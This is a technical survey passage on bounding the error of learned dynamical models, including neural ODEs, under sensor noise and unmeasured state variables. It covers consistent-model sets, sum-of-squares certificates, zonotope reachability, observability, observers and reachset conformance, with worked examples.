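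The difficulty is the product Aηₖ, in which both factors are unknown. With perfect sensors and only a process disturbance, the condition would be ‖xₖ₊₁ − A xₖ − B uₖ‖ ≤ w̄. The set would then be convex, so any average of two consistent models would also be consistent, and optimisation over the set would be comparatively easy. Measurement noise can make the set non-convex. An example has one state variable, no input, ε = 1, and the readings 0.5 and then 2. The first true state is between −0.5 and 1.5, and the second is between 1 and 3. If the first state was positive, a is at least 1/1.5 = 0.67. If it was negative, a is at most −2. The consistent set therefore has two separate pieces and excludes a = 0, the average of the consistent values −2 and 2.

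### Matrix inequalities

In *Controller synthesis for input-state data with measurement errors*, Bisoffi, Li and colleagues (2024) look for a feedback controller that stabilises every linear system in the consistent set. To do this, they first need a workable description of the set, and that description also yields error bounds.

Their main result assumes an energy bound, which limits the squared errors summed over the whole recording, not each error separately. With this kind of bound, they can eliminate the unknown errors exactly. They prove that suitable errors exist if and only if A and B satisfy one quadratic matrix inequality. For one state variable, no input and an energy limit E, it reads

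Σ (yₖ₊₁ − a yₖ)² ≤ E(1 + a²)

Dividing by 1 + a² turns the left-hand side into the sum of squared perpendicular distances that orthogonal distance regression minimises. The consistent slopes are those for which this sum is at most E. In the expanded inequality, the coefficient of a² is Σyₖ² − E, which is positive if the signal has more energy than the noise. The consistent slopes then form a single interval. Otherwise the set can split in two, as it did with the readings 0.5 and 2. Bisoffi and colleagues assume the matrix version of this signal-to-noise condition. This lets them write every consistent pair (A, B) as a fixed centre plus a scaled matrix of norm at most one, and every such sum is consistent. Because this parametrization is exact, their test for a stabilising controller succeeds if and only if one quadratic function can prove stability for the whole set.

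The set is exact only if the errors in successive pairs are treated as unrelated, although both pairs contain the same reading. Bisoffi and colleagues treat them this way so that the method also accepts data from several separate experiments. The set is still sound, but it doesn't use the information that reduced the hidden offset from 1.9ε to 0.1ε.

For example, a system with a = 0.9 starts at 10 and decays for ten steps. The readings happen to be exact, but the user knows only that each is within 0.1 of the true state. The last column gives the largest difference on |x| ≤ 10 between a model with slope 0.9 and any system consistent with the readings.

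| How the user applies the noise limit | Consistent slopes | Bound on the model error |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy over all pairs | 0.872 to 0.928 | 0.28 |
| Each pair separately | 0.881 to 0.919 | 0.19 |
| First and last readings of one trajectory | 0.8965 to 0.9035 | 0.035 |

The second row matches the floor of the residual inequality, 1.9 × 0.1. The third relies on ten steps multiplying the state by a¹⁰, which would make even a small error in a clearly visible by the end.

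Sensor specifications normally limit each error. Converting these limits into an energy bound makes the set of possible errors too large, because a single reading could then contain all the error allowed for the whole recording. Bisoffi and colleagues therefore give a second test that uses the limit on each sample directly. It combines the inequalities for all the pairs with non-negative weights, and it is only sufficient, so it can miss a controller that exists. They compared the tests on a simulated distillation column with seven states and three inputs, using 200 samples in which the state and input errors each had size at most about 0.007. The exact test found no controller with the converted energy bound, while the sufficient test found one with the original limits.

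### Sum-of-squares certificates

Another approach keeps the products of unknowns and describes the consistent set with polynomial constraints. Miller, Dai and Sznaier (2022), in *Data-Driven Stabilizing and Robust Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, developed it for noise with a bound on every component, and also allowed for input noise and process disturbance. Miller, Dai and Sznaier (2024), in *Data-Driven Superstabilizing Control under Quadratically-Bounded Errors-in-Variables Noise*, extended it to bounds on the length of each error vector and to energy bounds. They warn that the products can make the consistent set nonconvex or even disconnected.

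The 2024 method proves statements of the form "q(A, B) ≥ 0 for every consistent A and B", where q is a polynomial. It works in three steps:

1. For any fixed A and B, the conditions on the noise are linear equations and convex limits. Convex duality replaces the question of whether suitable noise exists by a search for multipliers, which depend on A and B but not on the noise.
2. The method restricts these multipliers to polynomials of limited degree.
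3. It then tries to write the remaining expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. A semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation problem, carries out this search.

A proof found by the search is valid at any degree, and a search that fails may still succeed at a higher degree. The 2022 paper proves that raising the degree eventually recovers the desired controller for two of the three kinds of stability it considers, under mild assumptions on the data and the size of the set.

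Miller and colleagues use these certificates for control, but the argument works for any such q. For instance, a certificate for q(A, B) = δ − (Ax + Bu − g(x, u))ᵢ would prove an upper limit of δ on the error in coordinate i at a given state and input. A second certificate, with the sign of the error term reversed, would give the lower limit.

Removing the noise variables makes the problem much smaller. With two states, two inputs and twelve samples, the original problem has 54 unknowns, and its largest matrix has 1540 rows at the second level of approximation. After the noise variables are removed, the problem has 8 unknowns, and its largest matrix has 135 rows. The number of unknowns no longer grows with the length of the recording, but it still grows with the square of the number of states.

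In their main test, Miller and colleagues generated 300 random systems of this size, with 14 samples each, state errors of up to 0.225 and input errors of up to 0.1. The best variant of their method found a controller for 71 of them. The per-sample test of Bisoffi and colleagues found one for 61, and their energy test for none. Miller's method and the per-sample test both succeeded on 38 systems, while 33 were solved only by the former and 23 only by the latter. Neither found a controller for more than a quarter of the systems, although these had only two states. These counts measure how often each method found a controller, not the width of an error bound. For some of the 300 data sets, there may be no single controller that works for every system consistent with the data.

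### Reachable sets directly from noisy states

To compute a reachable set, a user can propagate the whole set of models consistent with the data instead of a single learned model. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020) introduced a fast way to do this for linear systems. A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. A matrix zonotope uses matrices instead of vectors, so it can describe a set of models. The paper's "noisy data" contain only process disturbance, and the method treats the recorded states as exact.

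Write X₋ for the matrix of recorded states, U₋ for the inputs and X₊ for the states one step later. The unknown disturbances form a matrix W₋ in a known matrix zonotope, and

X₊ − W₋ = A X₋ + B U₋

If the recorded states and inputs vary enough, the stacked matrix of X₋ and U₋ has a right inverse. Multiplying by it gives [A B] for each possible W₋, and the results for all possible W₋ form a matrix zonotope that contains every model consistent with the data. At each step, the method multiplies the current reachable set by this set of models and adds the disturbance. The computed sets contain every state the true system can reach, because the true system is one of the models.

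Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, add measurement noise. With readings Y₋ and Y₊ in place of the states, and sensor errors V₋ and V₊, the equation becomes

Y₊ − (V₊ − A V₋) − W₋ = A Y₋ + B U₋

The rest of the method works unchanged if the user knows a matrix zonotope that contains V₊ − A V₋. This requires prior knowledge of the true system. The bounds on the sensor noise limit V₊ and V₋, but A V₋ also depends on how strongly the true A amplifies a sensor error. Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable set may be hard to find, since A is unknown.

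An upper limit on the size of A would be enough. With one state variable and |a| ≤ ā, each entry of V₊ − A V₋ is at most (1 + ā)ε, which is the floor of the residual inequality with ā in place of L. For the ten-step record above and ā = 1, the method gives slopes between 0.872 and 0.928, about the same range as the energy bound gives. The guarantee no longer holds if the true |a| exceeds ā.

Such a limit may not be available, so Alanwar and colleagues also offer a practical version that doesn't need it. It fits one model by least squares, finds the smallest and largest residual in each coordinate, and enlarges that range by the noise limits. They write the enlargement with a minus sign but define it as adding the reflected set, so it is not the unsound subtraction of noise described earlier. The range comes only from the recorded samples, so it is guaranteed only if the recording contains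 the most extreme combinations of model mismatch and sensor error in the whole region, which the user cannot check.

The test used a simulated system with five states, a process disturbance of up to 0.005 and measurement noise of up to 0.002 per coordinate. All three versions computed sets that contained the true reachable set, and the practical version gave the smallest. But the two versions with a guarantee used a noise set that the researchers built from the true matrix A. The noise, as specified, also had a single direction, so all five readings were off by the same amount at once, which gave smaller sets than independent errors would have.

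One of the guaranteed versions tightens the sets by discarding noise values that could not explain the data under any linear system. In a similar test without measurement noise, this refinement increased the computing time from about 8 milliseconds to 12 seconds.

### Nonlinear models

None of these treatments of measurement noise covers neural networks. Bisoffi and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work. Miller and colleagues use a duality step that requires conditions that are linear in the noise, and a nonlinear function of yₖ − ηₖ makes them nonlinear. Alanwar and colleagues give algorithms for polynomial systems and for general nonlinear systems with a known Lipschitz constant, but these treat the recorded states as exact. In the polynomial case, the method evaluates powers of the recorded states, and sensor noise changes these powers by amounts that depend on the unknown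 state.

Using a linear method on a nonlinear system is unsafe. The guarantee for Alanwar and colleagues' linear algorithm covers only linear systems, and when they applied it to a simulated chemical reactor, which is nonlinear, the computed sets failed to contain the true ones.

Martin, Schön and Allgöwer (2023), in *Guarantees for data-driven control of nonlinear systems using semidefinite programming*, point out that a finite set of samples cannot identify a nonlinear system without further knowledge. For a neural network, the Lipschitz bound of Knuth and colleagues still works if the residual inequality takes the place of exact errors at the data points. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, and b the largest distance from any point of the region to a reading taken under the same input. Each reading is within ε of a true state, so the error anywhere in the region is at most

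δ = max ‖rₖ‖ + (1 + L)ε + K(b + ε)

With ε = 0.001, L = 1, a largest residual of 0.002, b = 0.05 and K = 0.1, the bound is 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.0051 = 0.0091 per step. More than half of it comes from the last term, which depends on K, a value the user had to assume.

Data cannot supply an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant K. Alanwar and colleagues, like Knuth and colleagues, estimate K from the steepest slope between samples, and call this a good approximation if the data are evenly spread. To allow for noise, a user can subtract 2ε from the difference in outputs and add 2ε to the difference in inputs before dividing. The resulting slope is only a lower limit on K, because f must be at least that steep somewhere but could be steeper between samples.

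The (1 + L)ε term is easier to improve. A network verifier such as CROWN can enclose the outputs of g for all states within ε of a reading yₖ, which replaces the single L for the whole region. The model error at the true state is then at most ε plus the largest distance from yₖ₊₁ to any point in that enclosure.

### Bounded noise and random noise

Many sensors have noise that looks normally distributed and so has no strict limit. For such noise, Miller and colleagues choose limits that, with a stated probability, all the errors satisfy at once. In one example with 13 samples and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each of two state variables, they limit the length of every state error to 0.1056, about 3.5 standard deviations. With a matching limit on the input errors, all the limits hold together with 95% probability. Any conclusion that holds for every system in the consistent set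 then holds for the true system with at least that probability.

The noise limit must increase with the number of readings, because each additional reading could have a large error. For a single sensor with independent normal errors, the limit must be 2.8 standard deviations to contain all the errors in 10 readings with 95% probability, and about 4.05 for 1000 readings. The limit grows slowly, but averaging does not offset this growth in a worst-case bound.

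Knowing only a hard limit on sensor error can leave much more uncertainty about a constant offset c than also assuming that the errors are independent with zero mean. Suppose the system xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + c is at rest at 10c, and a sensor with error limit ε = 0.1 reads it 100 times. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, the average reading gives c with a standard error of about 0.0006. The hard limit alone guarantees c only to within 0.01 in the worst case, which occurs when the sensor makes the same error every time, a possibility that the assumption of independent, zero-mean errors excludes.

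The interval for c is usually narrower than in the worst case. The true resting state must be within ε of both the highest and the lowest reading, so the interval is narrow once some errors are near +ε and others near −ε. If the errors are uniformly distributed, its average width after n readings is 0.4ε/(n + 1), or about 0.0004 for ε = 0.1 and n = 100. This width shrinks as 1/n, faster than the error of an average, which shrinks as 1/√n. But it approaches zero only if ε is the exact limit on the errors. If the user assumes a limit of 0.1 and the real errors never exceed 0.05, the interval never becomes narrower than 0.01.

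### When the assumed noise limit is too small

Assuming too large a noise limit makes the bound wider than necessary, while assuming too small a limit can make it false. Suppose the same system is at rest at zero, so c = 0, and the sensor errs by up to 0.1, but the user assumes a limit of 0.06. The first three readings are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.08. A state within 0.06 of all three lies between 0.03 and 0.11, so the user concludes that c is between 0.003 and 0.011, which looks reasonable but excludes the true value of 0.

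If the fourth reading is −0.07, no state is within 0.06 of all four readings, so the consistent set is empty. This is the better outcome because it proves that at least one of the assumptions (the noise limit, the disturbance limit or the form of the model) is false, although it does not show which.

People often respond by increasing the limit until the set is no longer empty. Here that happens at 0.08, half the distance between the highest and lowest readings. The set then contains only the state 0.01, which is still wrong. The largest sensor error could be greater than the smallest limit that fits the data, but not less, so using that smallest limit leaves no margin.

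More data may not expose the problem either. Suppose the true state is always 0 and a badly calibrated sensor always reads 0.1 too high. Every reading is then 0.1, and the assumed noise limit of 0.06 puts the state between 0.04 and 0.16. This set excludes the true state but never becomes empty, however long the recording.

With random noise, more data can make the error bound less reliable. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, and the user sets the noise limit at three standard deviations. A single reading exceeds the limit with a probability of only 0.27%, but the chance of at least one violation among 1000 readings is 93%. Each violation can remove the true system from the consistent set, and later data cannot restore it. Not every violation does so, since a slightly different trajectory of the same system may still fit the readings.

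One remedy is to keep every model that fits all but a few of the readings. If the user allows ten exceptions among the 1000, the chance that more than ten readings violate the noise bound, which would exclude the true system, is about one in 8000. The resulting set is larger and harder to compute, because any ten readings could be the exceptions.

### Covering readings and covering states

A popular alternative requires no bound on the noise. The user runs the model on held-out data, collects the residuals and picks a radius q that 90% of them do not exceed. If future data come from the same source, a ball of radius q around the prediction will contain about 90% of future outcomes. Conformal prediction makes this procedure precise by adding a small correction for the finite number of residuals. It works for any model, including a neural network, and any noise distribution.

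But the outcomes in the held-out data are readings, so the guarantee covers future readings, not true states. For example, a model trained on the badly calibrated sensor's readings can learn to predict them perfectly. In that case q is zero, and the region contains every future reading but no true state, because each true state is 0.1 away from its reading.

If the measurement noise never exceeds ε, the next state is within q + ε of the prediction whenever the next reading is within q of it. A ball of radius q + ε around the prediction therefore covers the true state at least as often as a ball of radius q covers the reading. The larger ball is often larger than it needs to be, because q already includes the effect of noise on the readings.

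Without a hard limit on the noise, a region that covers readings still gives a weaker guarantee for the true states if the error of the next reading is equally likely to be positive or negative, and is independent of the state and the prediction. With a single state variable, when the true state lies outside the region, the noise can bring the reading back inside only if it pushes the reading towards the region, which happens at most half the time. The region therefore misses states at most twice as often as it misses readings, so a region that covers 90% of readings covers at least 80% of states.

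Both figures are averages over the kind of data used for calibration, so neither can replace δ. The region may be reliable where the recordings are dense and still fail almost every time in a rarely visited part of the state space.

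## State variables that no sensor measures

The bounds in the previous section assume a sensor for every state variable, but many machines have fewer. The encoders in a robot's joints, for instance, measure angles but not velocities. A model that uses only the measured variables can have an error that no amount of data removes, as in the first section's example of the mass on a spring.

### One reading, two futures

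Take the 1 kg mass again, now on a spring of stiffness 1 N/m, with position p and velocity v:

dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = −p

The sensor measures only p. From a starting state (p₀, v₀), the position after t seconds is p₀ cos t + v₀ sin t. The states (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give the reading 0, but 0.1 seconds later the mass is at +0.0998 m from the first and −0.0998 m from the second. A memoryless model, which predicts from the current reading alone, is therefore wrong by at least 0.0998 m for one of them, even with a perfect sensor. This minimum error grows with the prediction time until it reaches 1 m at 1.57 seconds, a quarter of a period.

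If both directions are equally common in the data, a least-squares fit predicts 0, and its residuals of ±0.0998 m are easy to mistake for sensor noise. If every recording is short and starts with the mass moving to the right, the model can fit both the training and held-out data perfectly, but its error is 0.2 m the first time the mass comes back.

A user can still get a sound result without any history by treating the velocity as an unknown input between −1 and 1 m/s. The computed set then widens by a metre per second in each direction and covers ±10 m after ten seconds, although a mass that starts at p = 0 with a velocity in this range never goes beyond ±1 m.

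### Observability

A longer record of readings may reveal the velocity. Buisson-Fenet, Morgenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Recognition Models to Learn Dynamics from Partial Observations with Neural ODEs*, use the standard definition from control theory. A system is observable within time t_c if, for every input and every pair of starting states x_a and x_b,

y_a(t) = y_b(t) for all t from 0 to t_c  ⇒  x_a = x_b

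In a nonlinear system, whether the sensor readings determine the state can depend on the input. Suppose dx₁/dt = u x₂, where u is the input and x₂ is constant, and the sensor measures x₁. Then x₂ affects the readings only while u is not zero. A suitable input reveals x₂, but the system is not observable in the strict sense, which requires that the state can be determined under every input.

For a linear system dx/dt = Ax with readings y = Cx, the reading and its derivatives at the start are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. If n is the number of state variables, derivatives from the nth onwards add no information. The system is therefore observable exactly when the matrix with the rows

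C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹

has rank n. For the mass on the spring, C = (1, 0) and CA = (0, 1), so the rank is 2 and the position readings determine the velocity.

Islam and Bhadani apply a related test to neural ODEs. They linearise the model along a chosen trajectory and compute the observability Gramian

W = ∫ Φᵀ Cᵀ C Φ dt

where C is the sensitivity of the readings to the state, and Φ converts a small deviation at the start into the deviation at a later time. For a small starting deviation d, the number dᵀWd is the total squared change in the readings. If W has full rank, every small deviation changes them. The test is local, and it applies to the learned model, which may differ from the machine in exactly this respect.

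The hidden variable can be hard to recover even when W has full rank. For the mass on the spring, the eigenvalues of W over 0.1 seconds are about 0.1 and 0.00008, so a deviation almost purely in the velocity hardly changes the readings. Over half a period, both eigenvalues are 1.57.

### Detectability

Suppose the machine also has a bearing whose temperature above its surroundings, s, follows ds/dt = −0.5s and does not affect the motion. The observability matrix for the three variables p, v and s still has rank 2, so the system is not observable. But the difference between any two possible values of s shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.5t). If s starts between 0 and 40 degrees, it is between 0 and 0.27 degrees ten seconds later.

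Control theorists call such a system detectable, which means that any two trajectories with the same inputs and the same readings for all time converge to each other. A linear system is detectable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking λI − A on top of C has rank n for every complex number λ whose real part is zero or positive. If the bearing instead heated itself, with ds/dt = +0.1s, the system would fail this test, and the uncertainty would grow about twentyfold in thirty seconds.

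Detectability gives an error bound only if the user also knows a limit on the starting value and the speed of the decay. An unknown heat input of up to w̄ would keep the uncertainty from vanishing, and s could stay as far as 2w̄ from zero. Because s never affects the position readings, its decay rate of 0.5 can't be estimated from them and must come from physics or a separate experiment. Brunel uses prior knowledge of this kind for unmeasured variables that enter their own equation linearly. He computes them by integrating that equation from a given starting value, with smoothed measurements as input. An error in the starting value fades if the hidden variables decay by themselves, and persists or grows otherwise.

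### Observable systems that data cannot tell apart

Observability is about finding the state when the equations are known. Whether ideal data also determine the equations is a question of identifiability. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, give a simple linear example:

dX₁/dt = −aX₁ + bX₂,  dX₂/dt = cX₁ − dX₂

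The sensor measures only X₁. Eliminating X₂ gives an equation for the measured variable alone:

d²X₁/dt² + (a + d) dX₁/dt + (ad − bc) X₁ = 0

Perfect data determine a + d and ad − bc, but not the four separate numbers. Each of the following systems is observable, because b is not zero, and all three can produce identical readings:

| a | b | c | d | a + d | ad − bc | X₂ when X₁ = 1 and dX₁/dt = 0 |
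|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the machine is unsafe when X₂ exceeds 1.5, only the third system is in danger, and no record of X₁ can show whether the machine is that system. Knowing that d = 2 rules out the third system but does not determine the scale of X₂.

Loman and colleagues prove that the right-hand side of a neural ODE is identifiable if and only if the full state is directly measured (which they call "observable"). A neural ODE with a hidden variable is therefore not identifiable, even if it is observable in the control-theory sense. Known structure can help. For example, fixing the equation dp/dt = v in advance forces the second variable to be the velocity.

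### Delay coordinates and the cost of noise

The simplest use of history is to give the model several past readings at once, known as delay coordinates. For the mass on the spring, two readings τ seconds apart are enough:

v(t) = [p(t) cos τ − p(t − τ)] / sin τ

If each reading is within ε of the true position, the error in v is at most ε(1 + |cos τ|)/|sin τ|. For ε = 0.001 m:

| Time between readings | Largest error in v |
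|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.200 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.020 m/s |
| 1.57 s (a quarter of a period) | 0.001 m/s |
| 3.0 s | 0.014 m/s |
| 3.14 s (half a period) | no limit |

The formula uses the exact equation of motion, so it avoids the curvature error of a difference quotient, but dividing by a short time still amplifies the noise. If the two measurements are half a period apart, the second position is the negative of the first whatever the velocity, so the pair contains no information about the velocity.

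Floris Takens proved in 1981 that delay coordinates can recover the state of a large class of nonlinear systems. His theorem applies to smooth deterministic systems without inputs, disturbances or noise, whose state stays on a bounded, closed surface of dimension d. For almost every choice of dynamics and smooth measurement function, in a precise topological sense, 2d + 1 equally spaced readings determine the state uniquely. The half-period spacing is an exception because adding more readings at that spacing does not help.

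When the theorem applies, some function of the past readings predicts the next one exactly, so a model with enough memory has no error floor like the 0.0998 m above. But the theorem doesn't limit how strongly noise can affect the reconstructed state. It also doesn't identify which physical state corresponds to a given list of readings, because that depends on the unknown dynamics.

### Observers

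An observer is an algorithm that updates an estimate of the state as readings arrive. The classical design, the Luenberger observer, runs a copy of the model and corrects it in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted readings:

dx̂/dt = g(x̂, u) + L(y − Cx̂)

If a linear system is observable, the user can choose the gain matrix L to make an initial error decay as fast as desired, provided that the model is exact. If the system is only detectable, some L still makes the error decay, but the hidden modes limit how fast.

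With a learned model, the estimate also contains the model's error. Suppose the learned stiffness of the spring is 1.02 N/m instead of 1. For positions within 1 m, the learned acceleration is then wrong by up to 0.02 m/s². With a gain that makes an initial error decay roughly as e^(−rt), and sensor noise of at most 0.001 m, the largest velocity error after a long time is:

| Decay rate r | From sensor noise | From model error | Total |
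|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.042 m/s |
| 10 per second | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.011 m/s |
| 100 per second | 0.074 | 0.0004 | 0.074 m/s |

A higher gain makes the estimate depend less on the model and more on the noisy readings.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Favors the Generalization of Neural ODEs*, prove a bound of this kind for a neural ODE whose states are all measured. If the learned vector field is wrong by at most γ, the estimation error converges to at most γ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the gain. They assume that γ exists but is unknown, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound. In their tests on a spiral curve, the error of 50-step predictions first fell as the gain increased, then rose because of noise.

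### Recognition networks

To train a neural ODE on partial measurements, a user needs a starting state for each recording. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues train a second network, the recognition model, to estimate this state from the readings in a short window. The neural ODE then runs forward from the estimate, and training adjusts both networks so that the predictions match the later readings.

The recognition model can take the readings directly, or it can take the output of an observer. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues favour the Kazantzis–Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observer, which does not need a copy of the model. It passes the readings through a stable linear filter,

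dz/dt = Dz + Fy

The effect of the filter's starting value fades, so z comes to depend only on the readings. If the system has no inputs, its state stays in a bounded region, and its past readings determine its present state, then for a suitable D with fast enough decay, some function converts z into an estimate that converges to the true state. With one sensor and two state variables, z needs three components. The function rarely has a known formula, so the recognition network learns an approximation. To estimate the state at the start of a recording, the method runs the filter backwards through the window.

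In a simulation of a two-storey building in an earthquake, with four state variables and one sensor, the prediction error levelled off once the window reached about 0.9 seconds, but with the KKL filter it kept falling as the window grew. Recognition models given only one reading did much worse on all three simulated systems in the benchmark. On the Van der Pol oscillator, one of the three, more sensor noise increased the error, but below a certain noise level a better sensor made little difference.

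Their test on a harmonic oscillator shows that a model can predict the measured variable well and still have the hidden variable wrong. They measured only the position p, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, and trained on 20 three-second recordings. An unrestricted neural ODE with a KKL filter had a median prediction error of 0.036 over nine-second test runs, but its second variable was a coordinate other than the velocity v that explained the readings equally well. A version with dp/dt = v and an energy-conserving structure built in had the same median error and recovered the physical velocity.

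Buisson-Fenet and colleagues also used data from a robotic exoskeleton with four state variables. Sensors measured two of them, the hip angle and the angular velocity of the thigh. Four recognition methods had errors of 0.11 to 0.18 on short runs, and 0.56 to 0.65 on longer runs at motor frequencies absent from the training data. On the longer runs, the errors fell to between 0.11 and 0.15 when a Kalman filter corrected the learned models with both measurements, and to between 0.34 and 0.44 when it used only the hip angle.

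The convergence guarantee covers only the exact conversion function, which the network approximates. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of a long window, so it does not bound the estimate's error after, say, one second.

### Partly known physics

Ghanem, Demirkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Physics Informed Neural ODEs With Partial Measurements*, use known equations for part of the system and a neural network for the unknown equations of hidden variables. Their method goes through the recording one reading at a time:

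1. Predict the next state with the current network.
2. Correct the whole state, including the hidden part, using the new reading, much as a Kalman filter does.
3. Adjust the network's weights so that its prediction moves closer to the corrected state.

They separate the second and third steps because adjusting the state and the weights together gave the network almost no training signal about the hidden variables. They scored the methods by the root-mean-square error in the state variables, divided by the range of the true values:

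| System | Ghanem and colleagues | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron | 0.154 | 0.239 |
| Yeast glycolysis | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| Cart with a swinging pole | 0.009 | 0.284 |
| Harmonic oscillator | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Electromechanical positioning system (real data) | 0.095 | 0.620 |

The first four systems are simulations. For the cart, the method received the position and angle but neither velocity. For the positioning system, it received the position and the motor input, and the researchers checked the result against the velocity, which was also in the data set. This check is stronger than comparing predicted and measured outputs. But the cart test replayed the control sequence from the training data, so it shows how well the model reproduces a known run. For the neuron, the researchers also tried new starting conditions.

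The method assumes what Ghanem and colleagues call state identifiability, meaning that different states along the trajectory give different readings. This is stricter than observability, which allows states to be told apart using a history of readings. The cart system may not satisfy the condition, because the pole can swing through the same angle at different speeds while the cart is in the same place. Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees are extremely difficult to provide, and the method has no guaranteed bound on the error in the hidden variables.

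### Neural ODEs that are observable by construction

Wendland, Freitag and Kschischo (2026), in *Observable Neural ODEs for Identifiable Causal Forecasting in Continuous Time*, restrict the form of the neural ODE so that its hidden variables always affect its output. With one measured variable and three state variables, their observable normal form is

dZ₁/dt = Z₂ + φ₁(Z₁, u)
dZ₂/dt = Z₃ + φ₂(Z₁, Z₂, u)
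dZ₃/dt = φ₃(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, u)
y = Z₁

Each φ is a neural network. The output gives Z₁. Subtracting φ₁ from the derivative of Z₁ gives Z₂, and the same operation on Z₂ gives Z₃. This works for any network weights. The mass on the spring has this form, with Z₁ = p and Z₂ = v. Each further variable requires another derivative of the readings, so the noise problem remains. In practice, Wendland and colleagues estimate the state with a recurrent network instead of differentiating.

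The application is predicting how patients respond to treatment. In a simulation of cancer therapy, the model received data on tumour volume and body weight from five monthly treatment cycles. Its error in predicting tumour volume one cycle ahead was 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for an otherwise identical neural ODE without the normal form. Six cycles ahead, the errors were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22.

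The normal form also reduced the average error in estimates of a treatment's effect on tumour volume, from 0.53 to 0.17. However, the remaining error was still about sixteen times the largest true effect, which was 0.011. On partly simulated data from sepsis patients, where the true effects were between 3.9 and 5.8 in size, the average error fell from 3.7 to 1.5.

The observability guarantee applies to the model's own variables. If the real system contains a variable that never affects the measurements, the model can fit the data perfectly without it. Wendland and colleagues note that reconstructing the state from a finite number of noisy readings remains approximate, and they leave measuring the uncertainty to future work.

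### The starting set for a reachability proof

A reachability proof covers the real system only if its starting set contains the true state, including the hidden variables. Suppose the sensor reads p = 0, two readings 0.1 seconds apart give v = 0.50 m/s, and the mass must stay below 0.51 m. The highest position the mass reaches is √(p² + v²). A proof that starts from the point estimate gives a maximum of 0.50 m, which is within the limit. But with sensor errors of up to 0.001 m, the true velocity could be as high as 0.52 m/s, which would carry the mass past 0.51 m.

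Some encoders output a probability distribution for the hidden state instead of a single value. If the network gives a standard deviation of 0.003 m/s, an interval of three standard deviations around 0.50 m/s extends only to 0.509 m/s, so the proof still succeeds even though its conclusion is false. Even the exact distribution would support only a probabilistic guarantee that depends on the assumed model and noise distribution. If the network only approximates that distribution, the stated probability may also be wrong.

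### Set-valued observers

A set-valued observer computes a set that contains every state compatible with the readings. Between readings, it propagates the set through the dynamics and enlarges it to account for the disturbance. When a new reading arrives, it discards the states that would require a sensor error larger than ε. For the mass on the spring, it might start with every velocity between −1 and 1 m/s. A second reading 0.1 seconds after the first narrows this range to an interval with a half-width of at most 0.020 m/s. If the two readings are a quarter of a period apart, the half-width is at most 0.001 m/s.

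If the observer uses a learned model, the enlargement must also cover the model error. With an acceleration error of up to 0.02 m/s², the possible velocity error increases from 0.020 to 0.021 m/s for readings 0.1 seconds apart, and from 0.001 to about 0.021 m/s for readings a quarter of a period apart. In the second case, an observer that ignores the model error would compute a much narrower interval, which might not contain the true velocity.

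The user therefore needs a bound on the model error to find the hidden state, but computing that bound with the previous section's residual inequality requires readings of every state variable. Set-valued methods avoid this circularity by assuming that part of the system is known.

*Simultaneous State and Unknown Input Set-Valued Observers* (2020) treats the unknown terms in the equations as arbitrary inputs and estimates them along with the state. This requires no assumption about how the unknown terms depend on the state. But an arbitrary input can take any value at the next instant, so a reachability proof must also bound the input.

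*Interval Observers for Simultaneous State and Model Estimation* (Khajenejad, Jin and Yong, 2020) presents a method that learns bounds on the unknown part of the dynamics while estimating the state. In *Computationally Efficient State and Model Estimation via Interval Observers* (Khajenejad and Jin, 2025), the state x follows a known function f(x, d), where d is a variable that changes according to an unknown function h(x, d). The sensor readings come from a known function of x and d. The user must supply limits on the noise and disturbance, a box that contains the starting values of x and d, and a Lipschitz constant for each component of h.

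At each step, the observer uses the intervals it has already computed for d to bound h. As in the earlier bounds on model error, the Lipschitz constant extends a bound from one point to its neighbours, so every earlier point gives a range for h at the current state. The observer takes the overlap of these ranges, allowing for uncertainty in the earlier points. It then uses the resulting bounds on h and the new reading to compute the next box for x and d.

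Khajenejad and Jin prove that the box always contains the true values and that the bounds on h never loosen as readings accumulate. They also choose the observer's gains so that the box's width stays bounded. The 2020 version had no such gains, so whether its intervals stayed narrow depended heavily on the system. It also required solving computationally demanding optimisation problems at every step.

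The method also works if h is the sum of a known function and an unknown remainder, and the observer then only has to bound the remainder. A trained network could serve as the known function, with its model error as the remainder. The proof still depends on the assumed Lipschitz constant. Khajenejad and Jin suggest estimating the constant from data if the user doesn't know it. As in the previous section, such an estimate can be too low, and the computed box may then exclude the true state.

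## Conformance tests on measured outputs

The interval observers in the previous section bound the hidden variables and the unknown dynamics together, but they depend on a Lipschitz constant that the user may have to guess. Conformance tests compare the model with the machine using only sensor readings. The user runs the same experiments on both, then enlarges the uncertainty in the model's starting state, disturbance and sensor error until the model's possible outputs include every recorded output.

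### Reachset conformance

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, gave this relation its name and formal definition. Let Yₜ(S, u) be the set of all outputs that a system S can produce at time t under the input signal u. A model M is a reachset-conformant model of a real system R if

Yₜ(R, u) ⊆ Yₜ(M, u) for every input signal u and every time t

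The outputs here are sensor readings, so the sets include the effect of sensor error as well as of different starting states and disturbances.

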